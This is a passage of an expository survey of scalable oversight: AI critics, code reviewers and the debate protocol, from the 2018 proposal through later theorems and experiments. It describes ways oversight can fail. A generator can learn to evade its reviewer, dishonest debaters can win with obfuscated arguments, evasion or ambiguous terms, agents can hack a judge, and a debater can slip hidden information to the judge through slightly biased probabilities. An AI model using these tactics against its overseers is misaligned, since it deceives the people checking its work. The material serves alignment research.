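In an adversarial game, the opponent can win by using flaws that the critic misses, so it tends to produce more of them until the critic learns to catch them. A critic trained on planted errors has no such opponent to expose what it misses, and it learns only about the kinds of errors that people plant. CriticGPT showed this weakness, because reinforcement learning taught it to ignore many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

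Suppose that 95 of every 100 bugs in a model's code are of a familiar type and 5 are of an unfamiliar type. A fixed critic catches 90% of the familiar bugs and none of the unfamiliar ones. If training removes every bug the critic catches, 9.5 familiar bugs and 5 unfamiliar ones remain. The unfamiliar type now makes up about a third of the bugs instead of a twentieth, even if the model never learns to evade the critic. If training also rewards evasion, the number of unfamiliar bugs could rise.

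The guarantee that these critics lack applied only if both players reached equilibrium, and nobody had shown that a pair of language models would. Giving it up for a stable critic with known gaps was reasonable in a research prototype, but it is riskier once developers train other models against the critic.

### Critics in the training loop

By late 2025, developers had added checks against errors invented by critics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a language model that both writes and verifies mathematical proofs. Having a program check the final number is not enough, because a correct number can follow from a faulty argument and many proofs have no final number. But a verifier rewarded only for giving the right grade could correctly give a bad proof a low grade while citing a mistake that isn't there. DeepSeek's researchers therefore added "meta-verification", a second check on the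 verifier's criticisms, which greatly reduced the number of invented issues.

Training alternated between verifying proofs and writing them. A better verifier helped to train a better proof writer, which was also rewarded for finding and fixing problems in its own drafts. The writer's new proofs were harder to verify, so the developers used more computation to check them and trained the verifier on the results, with no human grading. This brings back part of the adversarial design, since the verifier keeps learning from the writer's latest work. But the verifier is trained to be accurate, not to defeat the writer, and if all its checks miss the same kind of error, the automatic labels will miss it too.

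*RLAC* (2025) goes further and trains a critic and a generator directly against each other. For each answer, the critic names one requirement that the answer probably fails to meet. For a short biography, this might be that the date of birth is correct. A separate validator then checks that requirement, and the result trains both players. In simplified form, the objective is

max_g min_c E[V(s, a, c)]

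where the generator g writes an answer a to instruction s, the critic chooses a requirement c, and V is 1 if the validator finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. An invented flaw gains the critic nothing as long as the validator is right. The generator cannot rely on a fixed blind spot either, because the critic can learn to look there. What remains is the validator, whose mistakes both players can learn to exploit.

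OpenAI took a different approach to false alarms in the successor to CriticGPT, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described as a reviewer for its Codex programming models. They considered CriticGPT unsuitable for practical use. The new reviewer can read a project's entire code and run it, which let it catch more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms. It is supposed to comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

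P(correct) × savings − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, suppose that a real bug report saves an hour, that any report takes 10 minutes to check, and that a false one wastes another 20 minutes. The reviewer should then comment only if it is more than 37.5% sure the bug is real.

Trębacz and colleagues use a different checker to train the models that write code. This checker can tolerate false alarms, so it is meant to catch as many errors as possible, and it can use extra information about the task. They warn that using one checker for both purposes could make both worse, since a model trained to pass its checks might learn overly cautious or stylized habits.

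By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. *Comprehension Audits* claims that no frontier laboratory has documented using a scalable oversight protocol in production. That claim therefore holds only if a single AI reviewer does not count as a protocol.

The same underlying model writes Codex's code and reviews it, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to evade its own checks. They can't measure this directly, but they compare how often programmers change their code after a review comment. Programmers do so 46% of the time when Codex wrote the code and 53% when a person did. They concluded that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. But when they limited the reviewer's computation, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. Neither test can count bugs that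 no human or machine reviewer has noticed, which are the kind a model would produce if it had learned to evade review.

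## What did the debate game promise in 2018?

When a critic invents a flaw, as CriticGPT sometimes did, the overseer may not notice. One remedy is to let the AI that wrote the answer reply to the criticism, then let the critic reply to that, and so on. Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, turned this idea into the debate game.

### The rules

The simplest version has two agents, here called Alice and Bob, and a human judge:

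1. Both agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent gives an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that "said the most useful true thing."
5. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to win the verdict.

The agents choose which side to take, and both can argue for the truth. One model can act as both agents through self-play, and a second model can replace the human judge in most debates, as in RLHF. After training, users can skip the debate and take the model's opening answer, which would have survived a debate if training worked.

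An answer can be far too long for the judge to read. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gave the example of a 300-page book with a malicious argument buried in the middle. The opponent, which has written a rival book, only has to point to that passage, so the best opening move is to write a book without a malicious argument.

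### Where the idea came from

Irving and colleagues wrote that they found debate while trying to better understand Christiano's amplification. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into subquestions for an AI to answer, and the AI learns to imitate that person. The person has to think of the right subquestions. Irving gave the example of reviewers assessing a résumé who don't want to be racist, but don't think to ask whether the applicant's name is influencing their decision. In debate, an AI would raise the issue if doing so helped it win.

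In a forum discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, Christiano recalled that he had favored debates in 2015 for a similar reason. An error might lie so deep in a tree of subquestions that amplification never reaches it during training, but a debater that stands to gain from the error can steer toward it.

Irving also arrived at the debate game in another way. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had considered training one module to explain an AI's answers, another to explain the explanations, and so on, but this seemed ridiculous. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo showed how well machine learning could handle zero-sum games. If each module looks for flaws in the previous module's output, the series becomes a zero-sum game.

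This recursion is the main thing debate added to the earlier proposals. Christiano's comparison game ends once both agents have answered, and a critic stops after raising an objection. Debate was also meant to take place in ordinary language, because people use it to discuss abstract and moral questions.

### How a dispute narrows

Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which the judge had not considered. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, and he wins if Alice has no answer to that.

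The judge doesn't have to compare the beaches, prices and climates of every destination, because the dispute has narrowed to how fast a passport office works. Alice also cannot switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska. One forum commenter objected that a skilled Alice would know Bob had a good reply and so would not bring up the passport. This is true, so the example shows how a dispute narrows but not how perfect players would behave.

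Counting prime numbers, another example from the paper, shows why narrowing can expose a lie. Suppose the question is how many of the numbers from 0 to 15 are prime. The correct answer is 6, but Alice says 7. In each round, Alice must split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob picks the half to dispute next:

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob disputes |
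|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

Alice has now committed to the claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that 15 is 3 × 5. The judge otherwise only had to check that each pair of counts added up. Two correct counts cannot add up to a false total, so Bob always had a false count to dispute. If Alice had answered 6 and split it honestly, Bob would have had none. A debate over 16 numbers takes four rounds, and a debate over about a trillion takes only 40.

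### The complexity argument

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Complexity theorists usually consider such algorithms feasible. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, which returns 1 to accept and 0 to reject. They asked which questions q this judge could settle with different kinds of help.

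Without help, the judge can settle the problems in a class called P. If one AI may propose a solution x, the judge can settle any question of the form

there exists an x such that H(q, x) = 1

These questions make up the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, as with a large Sudoku puzzle. The vacation question does not fit this form, because looking at "Alaska" does not reveal whether somewhere else is better. It needs a second clause:

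there exists an x such that, for all y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Here x is Alice's destination, y is any rival that Bob might name, and H checks that x is at least as good as y. The judge could not try every y, but Bob is already looking for one that makes H return 0. If a perfect Bob cannot find one, none exists. Each "there exists" is a turn for Alice and each "for all" is a turn for Bob, so a longer debate settles a longer chain:

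there exists an x₀ such that, for all x₁, there exists an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Chess players reason the same way when they say that White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move that wins. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, chains like this cover all of PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns, and theorists think it is much larger than NP. A judge that can check only NP answers from a single AI can therefore decide any problem in PSPACE by watching two optimal debaters.

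Irving and colleagues contributed the proposal to use a debate game to train AI, but the mathematics was not new. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of all-powerful players convincing a polynomial-time judge back to work on "alternating Turing machines" that Chandra and co-authors published in 1981. The proof in the 2018 paper takes two sentences and relies on a textbook theorem.

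A later result shows that the judge needs to read very little of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that is wrong. If the computation is a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate Bob chose and 3 for its two inputs and output. The researchers also proved that, for every problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, though the debaters may still have to write a great deal.

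### What the argument assumes

The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that each debater finds the best statement among exponentially many, which no real model can do. When debaters are limited, the dishonest one can use an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that the honest one cannot locate.

The theorem also requires a judge that is unbiased, applies H without error, and never loses track of a long exchange. Any evidence the debaters reveal must be genuine, since two agents cannot usefully argue about a coin that nobody uncovers.

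Random events cause a further problem. Irving and colleagues showed that a debate can check a long simulation by halving it, much as in the prime example, but only if each step has a single correct result. Suppose a simulation involves 20 coin flips and Alice reports 20 heads. Each flip is plausible by itself, so Bob can't point to a false step, yet the whole sequence has less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. Irving and colleagues knew of no natural set of rules that would solve this, and described their complexity results as "analogies only".

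### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

When the judges are human, the proposal depends on a hypothesis that Irving and colleagues called their central claim: in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They considered this an empirical question whose answer could vary between settings.

Irving and colleagues were hopeful mainly because a liar has to keep inventing details that fit the facts. They built a website where two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who cannot see it. Each debater may reveal only one pixel per debate. In their example, the honest player says that a small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its center. The liar, arguing for a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually the liar runs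 out of stories, and the honest player reveals the pixel that decides the debate. Irving and colleagues reported that the honest player tended to win these informal games, even though they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar time to think.

Much of the 2018 paper is about why debate might work less well on questions harder than whether a photograph shows a cat. A judge may already believe the lie, and people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they agree with. Bob's refutation may also depend on premises that both agents accept but the judge does not. The paper suggests using several judges, training them, or finding out which topics people judge badly.

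The judge may also fail to understand the dispute. In a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, the final disagreement may be a single inference full of terms the judge has never seen. The judge might still be able to check its logical form, but the paper says readers will probably feel uneasy relying on this. Irving also told the Future of Life Institute he worried that if a model needed human-level ability to judge debates, developers would have to align the judge before using it to align the debaters. He hoped that checking one statement against the next would be easier than producing a long argument, but considered the problem unresolved.

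Commenters on the forum raised two objections. The first was that debate would work against conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. An honest Alice will overrate some pieces and underrate others. Bob can ignore the underrated ones and attack whichever piece Alice overrated most, even if the errors cancel out and the conclusion is right. Christiano was fairly optimistic that some change to the rules could fix this. The second objection was that short debates favor answers with short defenses. An AI that writes software might neglect good design, which takes a long time to justify, and focus on speed, which is easy to demonstrate. Irving agreed that this bias exists, but said one could also call it a bias toward answers "that we can be confident of".

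Training could go wrong even if honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues described a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. They also admitted that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. But rewarding both agents for honesty seemed to them to make the game worse. The judge has no independent test of honesty, so the agents could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward.

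"AI safety via debate" suggests that short statements would make it harder for an AI to manipulate the judge psychologically, since the opposing debater could expose the attempt before it succeeded. But Christiano, a co-author, wrote on the forum that he was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack."

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) examines when the central claim holds and proposes measuring a debate's design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. It finds that even in a very simple kind of debate, agents can have reasons to confuse the judge or to stall to avoid losing.

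### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize digits from a few random non-black pixels. The two debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time, up to four or six in total, and could not lie about them. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

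| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar need not commit | Debate, liar commits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| **6** | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The first column gives the judge's accuracy without debate, and the other two show how often the honest player won. Irving and colleagues emphasized the last column, where the liar must name a digit before the first move. This is closer to the intended game, in which debaters state their answers at the start. But part of the gain comes from an easier task, because the judge compares two digits instead of choosing among ten. In the middle column, the judge considers all ten digits, and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong one. Debate improved accuracy there by 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 points with six.

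Irving and colleagues suggested that the advantage arose because an image is more likely to contain pixels that demonstrate the truth than pixels that support a lie. The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. This may be because the rules did not let the honest player show a black spot where an 8 would have a white line.

The experiment did not test whether training produces honest agents, because the debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, and the researchers assigned one of them to be honest. The researchers also compared debate only with random pixels, so the results do not show whether the judge needed two debaters or just better-chosen evidence.

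### The 2026 rerun

A 2026 rerun of the experiment added the missing comparison, consultancy, in which one AI argues to the judge with no opponent. The rerun divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. A consultant picked all four, while in a debate each side picked two. The first agent could choose any answer and tried to convince the judge of it, so the main measure was how often that answer was true.

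The researchers used MNIST, a set of clothing pictures and a set of color photographs. They also made an altered version of each set, without the simple statistical differences that make the categories easy to tell apart. These are the results for two of the six sets when each side of the debate had one turn:

| | Handwritten digits | Altered clothing pictures |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed judge, consultancy** | 90.4% | 50.6% |
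| **Fixed judge, debate** | 95.3% | 73.3% |
| **Trained judge, consultancy** | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| **Trained judge, debate** | 93.4% | 75.4% |

The fixed judge, like the one in 2018, had learned only from random evidence. With that judge, debate beat consultancy on all six sets. To find out why, the researchers varied how hard the agents optimized. They ranked each agent's options from best to worst for that agent and had it choose at random among the top few, so fewer options meant a stronger agent. As the consultant grew stronger, its answers became less accurate on every set, by 3 to 23 points, because it found rare combinations of cells that fooled the judge. This is judge hacking, meaning reward hacking that exploits a judge's errors. Debate's accuracy stayed about the same because the opponent could spoil those combinations.

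But debate added little beyond this protection. When the agents chose cells at random, the first agent named the answer that the judge favored on average over all possible selections. This answer was right for 93.5% of the digits and 72.5% of the altered clothing pictures. With two equally strong debaters, debate never beat this method by more than 2.9 percentage points on any dataset.

The trained judge kept learning from the evidence the agents showed it, so it could adapt to how they chose that evidence. With this judge, debate had no meaningful advantage over consultancy. This counts against the complexity argument, which assumes a judge that makes the best possible use of what the debaters reveal. However, the judge learned from the correct labels, which an overseer would not have for the hard questions debate is meant to answer. Irving and colleagues had kept their judge fixed for this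 reason. The agents facing the trained judge also searched less thoroughly. The consultant, for example, considered only about 2% of possible selections, so it had less chance of finding one that would fool the judge.

Both experiments gave the judge too little evidence, while the complexity argument is about a judge with too little computing power. Debaters who can only reveal pixels also cannot explain anything, as they could with words. The 2026 researchers tried a minimal substitute for words by letting the agents attach a one-bit signal to each cell they revealed. The signals barely changed accuracy because the agents mostly used them to repeat the first agent's answer, which the judge already knew.

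## Why were the rules of debate rewritten?

Language models were still too weak in 2019 to hold useful debates in words, so in the second half of that year Beth Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving ran trials at OpenAI with people playing the AIs. They reasoned that a layperson who pays a physicist according to how good the answers look will get lazy and incorrect answers, and that training an AI on a layperson's ratings would go wrong in the same way. If a set of rules gave human experts a reason to be honest with laypeople, developers could later use similar rules to train AIs.

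### Physics puzzles and a ten-minute judge

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the trials in *Writeup*, a forum post from early 2020. One debater honestly defended the correct answer to a question, while the other defended a clearly worse one. At first the debaters exchanged statements of up to 350 characters, and workers hired online judged the transcripts. The researchers worried that these workers rushed. But smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer either.

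The team then set a target for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, because they wanted honesty to have an advantage that was obvious without statistics. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but confuse most people. In one, readers must say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.) The team had trouble with a question about slinkies, because videos showed what a slinky does but none of their debaters could explain why.

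Evasion worked well for dishonest debaters. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice were unevenly dense. The dishonest side pretended not to understand, then asked its own question to regain control of the conversation. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Dishonest debaters also won by choosing how to break a problem down, then making claims that were individually true but supported the wrong answer.

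Barnes and colleagues responded with a stricter format. In each round, both debaters simultaneously state their case in two to four short claims, then object to each other's claims. The next round covers one of the disputed objections. Whoever wins the last and narrowest round wins the debate. To be cautious, the researchers let the dishonest side choose which objection to pursue.

### Cross-examination

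Narrower rounds made ambiguity a bigger problem, because a debater with 250 characters cannot define every term. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the total does not, so the water doesn't spill. The dishonest side said it had meant the ice alone if the honest side disputed the increase, and the ice and the air if the honest side disputed the spill.

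Cross-examination relies on the ability to copy an AI. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organizers save a copy of the debater at that moment. The opponent can question the copy later and show the judge its answer. The copy has no information about which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it cannot choose the most convenient meaning. The honest side disputes the spill if the copy answers "the ice alone", and the increase if it answers "the ice and the air". If copies give different answers, the honest side shows the judge the contradiction.

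The researchers couldn't copy a human debater, so they devised substitutes. In one, a debater surprised by an answer could rewind the debate to where the term first appeared and continue from there. In another, a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate answered the question.

In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP. Roughly, NEXP covers any answer supported by an argument whose individual steps a person can check, even if the whole argument is exponentially long.

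The team kept finding tactics and adding rules through 2020. Barnes and Christiano listed them in *Debate update*, a post from that December. These are some of them:

| Dishonest tactic | Added rule |
|---|---|
| **Making true claims that are misleading together** | A debater can move the debate to whether the claims support the answer |
| **Returning to the same question so that the debate never ends** | Choosing the next topic costs a debater a little of its score |
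| **Overstating how certain a claim is** | A proper scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities |

The last rule matters because a simple win-or-lose verdict rewards overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the dishonest debater averages −0.18 points and the honest one −0.10, so exaggerating lowers a debater's expected score.

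The researchers also became more selective about judges. They accepted people who got all five questions right on a reasoning test but at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would be careful but still need help.

### One wrong step in a hundred

The new rules did not stop one tactic. Barnes met an early case of it while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The honest side knew that, without friction, the two jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one jet would go farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

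Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can only challenge a step at random, so it finds the flaw in one debate out of 100. In the other 99, the judge examines a correct step and the dishonest debater wins. The odds are worse for longer arguments. If a debate splits a claim in two for 20 rounds, it ends at one of about a million steps, so random choices lead to a single flawed step about once in a million debates.

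The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments. Suppose the honest side presents 100 correct steps, and the dishonest side replies that one of them must be wrong but it can't tell which. Much as before, the judge sees a long argument, a vague complaint, and a step that turns out to be correct. Siding with the argument would reward obfuscation, but the judge can't always side with the complaint without punishing honest experts whose subject is complicated.

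These arguments are easy to construct. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks some statement A that neither side knows to be true or false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true under the usual rules of logic. Exactly one claim is wrong, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and still only one is false.

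Barnes and Christiano thought they could build arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments on the same questions looked fairly similar. They had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in, and a judge sometimes had to be at least 99% sure of a step to rule correctly.

In the discussion of the post, a reader suggested that the honest side could shift the debate to whether the other side's argument was suspicious. This works if the honest side can explain its suspicion. But an expert may distrust an argument because years of solving problems have taught them that its approach gets messy, and that intuition is hard to justify to a layperson step by step.

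### What the 2018 argument had assumed

In the 2018 example, Alice miscounts the primes in a range, and Bob always knows which half to dispute because he can count the primes in each half himself. If he couldn't, he would do no better than guessing, and the PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues, which assumes optimal play, would not apply.

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail when the best move is too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that people can often create this situation deliberately, in ordinary language. They concluded that if the debaters can only do a feasible amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can toss coins. The judge could already settle NP problems with a single AI, so most of the theoretical benefit of a second debater disappears.

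Laboratories still considered obfuscated arguments a problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, says that an opponent faced with an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess at random.

Barnes and Christiano still trusted an argument if it was small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or if it could be wrong only if it contained many flaws. Later researchers built a new set of rules around each of these exceptions.

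### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) replaced the 2018 rules with ones under which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even if its dishonest opponent can use exponentially many. "Doubly-efficient" means that both the judge's work and the honest debater's work stay manageable.

The main change is that Alice has to write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. If it has 100 steps, Bob reads all 100 and points to the bad one, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't hide a flaw inside a claim that is too hard to check, because she has to break every such claim down. For example, to claim that a huge number has no factors, she would have to write out every division, and she would run out of time long before Bob did.

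The new rules also cover random events, which the 2018 rules had handled badly. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out that version as follows:

1. Alice claims that some procedure, which may consult people whose judgments vary, says "yes" at least two-thirds of the time.
2. For each step of the procedure, she states the probability of the next result.
3. Alice and Bob each contribute a random number, and the two together determine the result, so neither controls it.
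4. Bob can stop the debate at any step by disputing Alice's probability.
5. If he does, the judge samples that one step many times and compares the average with Alice's figure. If he never does, the result of the last step stands.

Alice can no longer get away with reporting 20 heads in a row, because she doesn't choose how the coins land.

The guarantee assumes that small errors in the human judgments have only a small effect on the answer. The procedure must be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if each judgment's probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer is off by at most K times δ. The work is also manageable only in theory. With the constants Holland and colleagues give for the proof, settling one dispute takes at least 20 million samples when K is 1. A practical version would presumably use looser constants but would still need repeated judgments of the disputed step.

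Having to write out the whole argument is a more serious limitation. A reader had suggested something similar in a comment on Barnes and Christiano's post. The reply was that it would work, and was close to how debates might run in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post from 2024, explains why many are too long. An AI may reach an answer through a short computation that uses its own concepts, while the version a person could follow is far too long for the AI to produce. The debaters can then explore only a small part of the long version, and the obfuscated arguments problem returns.

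### Putting a probability on every claim

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to exploring one small part of an argument but changed what the second debater has to do. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
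2. Alice breaks her case into a few subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

In every round, Alice gains points in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she correctly predicts its direction, and loses points if she gets the direction wrong. In the early rounds, the error is the gap between Bob's probability for a claim and the probability implied by those he gave its subclaims. In the last round, it is the gap between his probability and the person's judgment. Alice also gets an initial reward that depends on how likely Bob thought her answer was to be right.

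The argument with one wrong step in 100 shows why this helps. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the flaw, so he gives the conclusion a probability of zero. He then says that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the one, which makes every step 99% likely to be true. His numbers are consistent with each other, because the conclusion needs all 100 steps. Alice now has to bet against one of the 99% figures. If she bets that it is too low, she gains 0.01 points when the step is correct and loses 0.99 when it is wrong:

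0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Betting that it is too high also averages zero. Alice earns nothing from the initial reward either, because Bob gave her answer no chance of being right. Not knowing where the flaw lies now hurts the debater who made the argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees. If Alice is dishonest, Bob always has a strategy that keeps her average reward low and takes only moderately more computation than hers. If Alice is honest, she can earn a positive average reward against any Bob, as long as she knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable.

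An argument is stable if small errors in its parts have only a small effect on its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρ times ε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to bring their share down to half, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100. If one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion certainly fails.

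The protocol therefore rejects a correct argument with 100 essential steps as well as a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered this unavoidable, because the protocol cannot tell the two apart, and preferred rejecting both to accepting both. So prover-estimator debate does not solve the obfuscated arguments problem for long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested having the debaters prove mathematical subclaims in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check the proofs, and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

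The guarantees also apply only on average over many questions, so a particular verdict can still be wrong. The bound on Bob's computation grows eightfold with every subclaim Alice adds, so she can list only a few at a time. The proof builds Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator of reasonable size exists, but not how to train one.

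The first version of the paper also contained an error. The main theorem did not hold because the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and corrected the definition, and the revised paper of July 2026 lists them as authors.

### Simpler rules and a limit on improvement

Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. In it, Bob can respond to Alice's subclaims either by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or by picking a subclaim to debate further.

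Suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers in a field support some claim, and concludes that most do. A single bad paper would overturn her conclusion, so Bob objects and wins. If she instead says that two-thirds of the papers support the claim, Bob picks one of those papers at random. If her conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counted don't support the claim, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking a bad one.

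When the subclaims have subclaims of their own, these chances multiply. With three levels, Bob catches a false conclusion in at least one debate in 64, so about 300 debates are enough to catch it 99% of the time. If each claim has 99 subclaims, a full check would cover almost a million claims.

This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, which makes training harder.

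Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can ask people questions but assumes nothing about how their answers relate. The number of judgments needed to find a flaw grows at least as fast as ρ raised to the number of levels in the argument, which matches their own protocol. Further progress on unstable arguments will therefore need assumptions about how people judge.

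In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues found a similar limit on the judge's time by showing how few bits of a debate the judge has to read. If the answer depends on every part of a million-bit question, the judge has to read about 20 bits, or at most three fewer if it chooses them at random. But they assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the flaw in an argument. They left open whether the judge's work stays this small when the debaters' computing power is limited, as it is in the obfuscated arguments problem.

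### Correct verdicts and hidden aims

Even in a debate that always reaches the right verdict, the debaters can choose which true claims to present, in what order, and how to phrase them. Holland and colleagues examined how a debater could use this freedom under the rules of doubly-efficient debate.

Those rules penalize Alice only if one of her probabilities is off by more than a small tolerance, which is 1/600 when K is 1. She can therefore push every probability slightly up or slightly down to pass the judge information unrelated to the question. Each push reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and small pushes don't affect who wins. Holland and colleagues proposed comparing Alice's probabilities across many rounds to catch a persistent bias, which limits the tactic but does not eliminate it. Their result is mathematical, and they did not show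 a trained model doing this.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) gives another example of how heavily results can depend on details. In a very simple model, agents who slightly prefer the user to be wrong all tell the truth if their number is even and all lie if it is odd.

### Debaters who have to learn

Most of this theory assumes that the debaters already know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) objected that debate is meant to train models, so the models have to learn how the judge decides from the verdicts. This is harder than ordinary learning because the models never see the correct answer, only whether a particular debate convinced the judge.

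Lechner and colleagues found problems that models can't learn if they compete, but can learn after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate to find out what the judge accepts. This weakens the case for zero-sum debate as a training method. However, cooperation is safe only if the models' goal is to find the right answer, which an overseer can't assume.

They also found that debate can magnify the judge's errors. In ordinary learning of this kind, ten wrong labels need not cause many more than ten extra mistakes in the long run, but in debate the number of mistakes can be several times the number of wrong verdicts, with no upper limit on that multiple across problems. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how close real questions come to them.

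### An attempt to train it

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, June 2026) was the first published attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. It used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover had to defend one of the answers by breaking it into subclaims, and the estimator gave a probability for each. Commercial models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) replaced the human judge at the end of a debate.

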